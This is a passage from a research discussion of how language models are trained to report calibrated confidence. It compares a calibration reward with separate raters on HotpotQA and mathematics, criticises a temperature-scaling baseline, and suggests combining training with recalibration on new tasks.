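On familiar questions, the separate rater was nearly as good as the calibration reward on HotpotQA and better at ranking mathematics answers. On new questions, the calibration reward did better after training on either HotpotQA or mathematics. A second rater, trained with a squared penalty, had a lower ECE on new questions after mathematics training (0.27) but a higher one after HotpotQA training (0.33).

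None of these experiments compares training with a recalibration formula properly fitted to past results. Xuan and colleagues included a simple correction called temperature scaling, but fixed its one setting in advance, so outperforming it shows little about how well recalibration can work.

When tasks change, a recalibration formula can become wrong without warning, but a user can refit it with a new batch of audited results. Trained ratings still partly separate right answers from wrong ones on new tasks, though they can be far too high or too low on average, as on SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA. A developer can combine the two methods by training a model to rate its right answers higher than its wrong ones, then recalibrating the ratings on a small sample of the new tasks.
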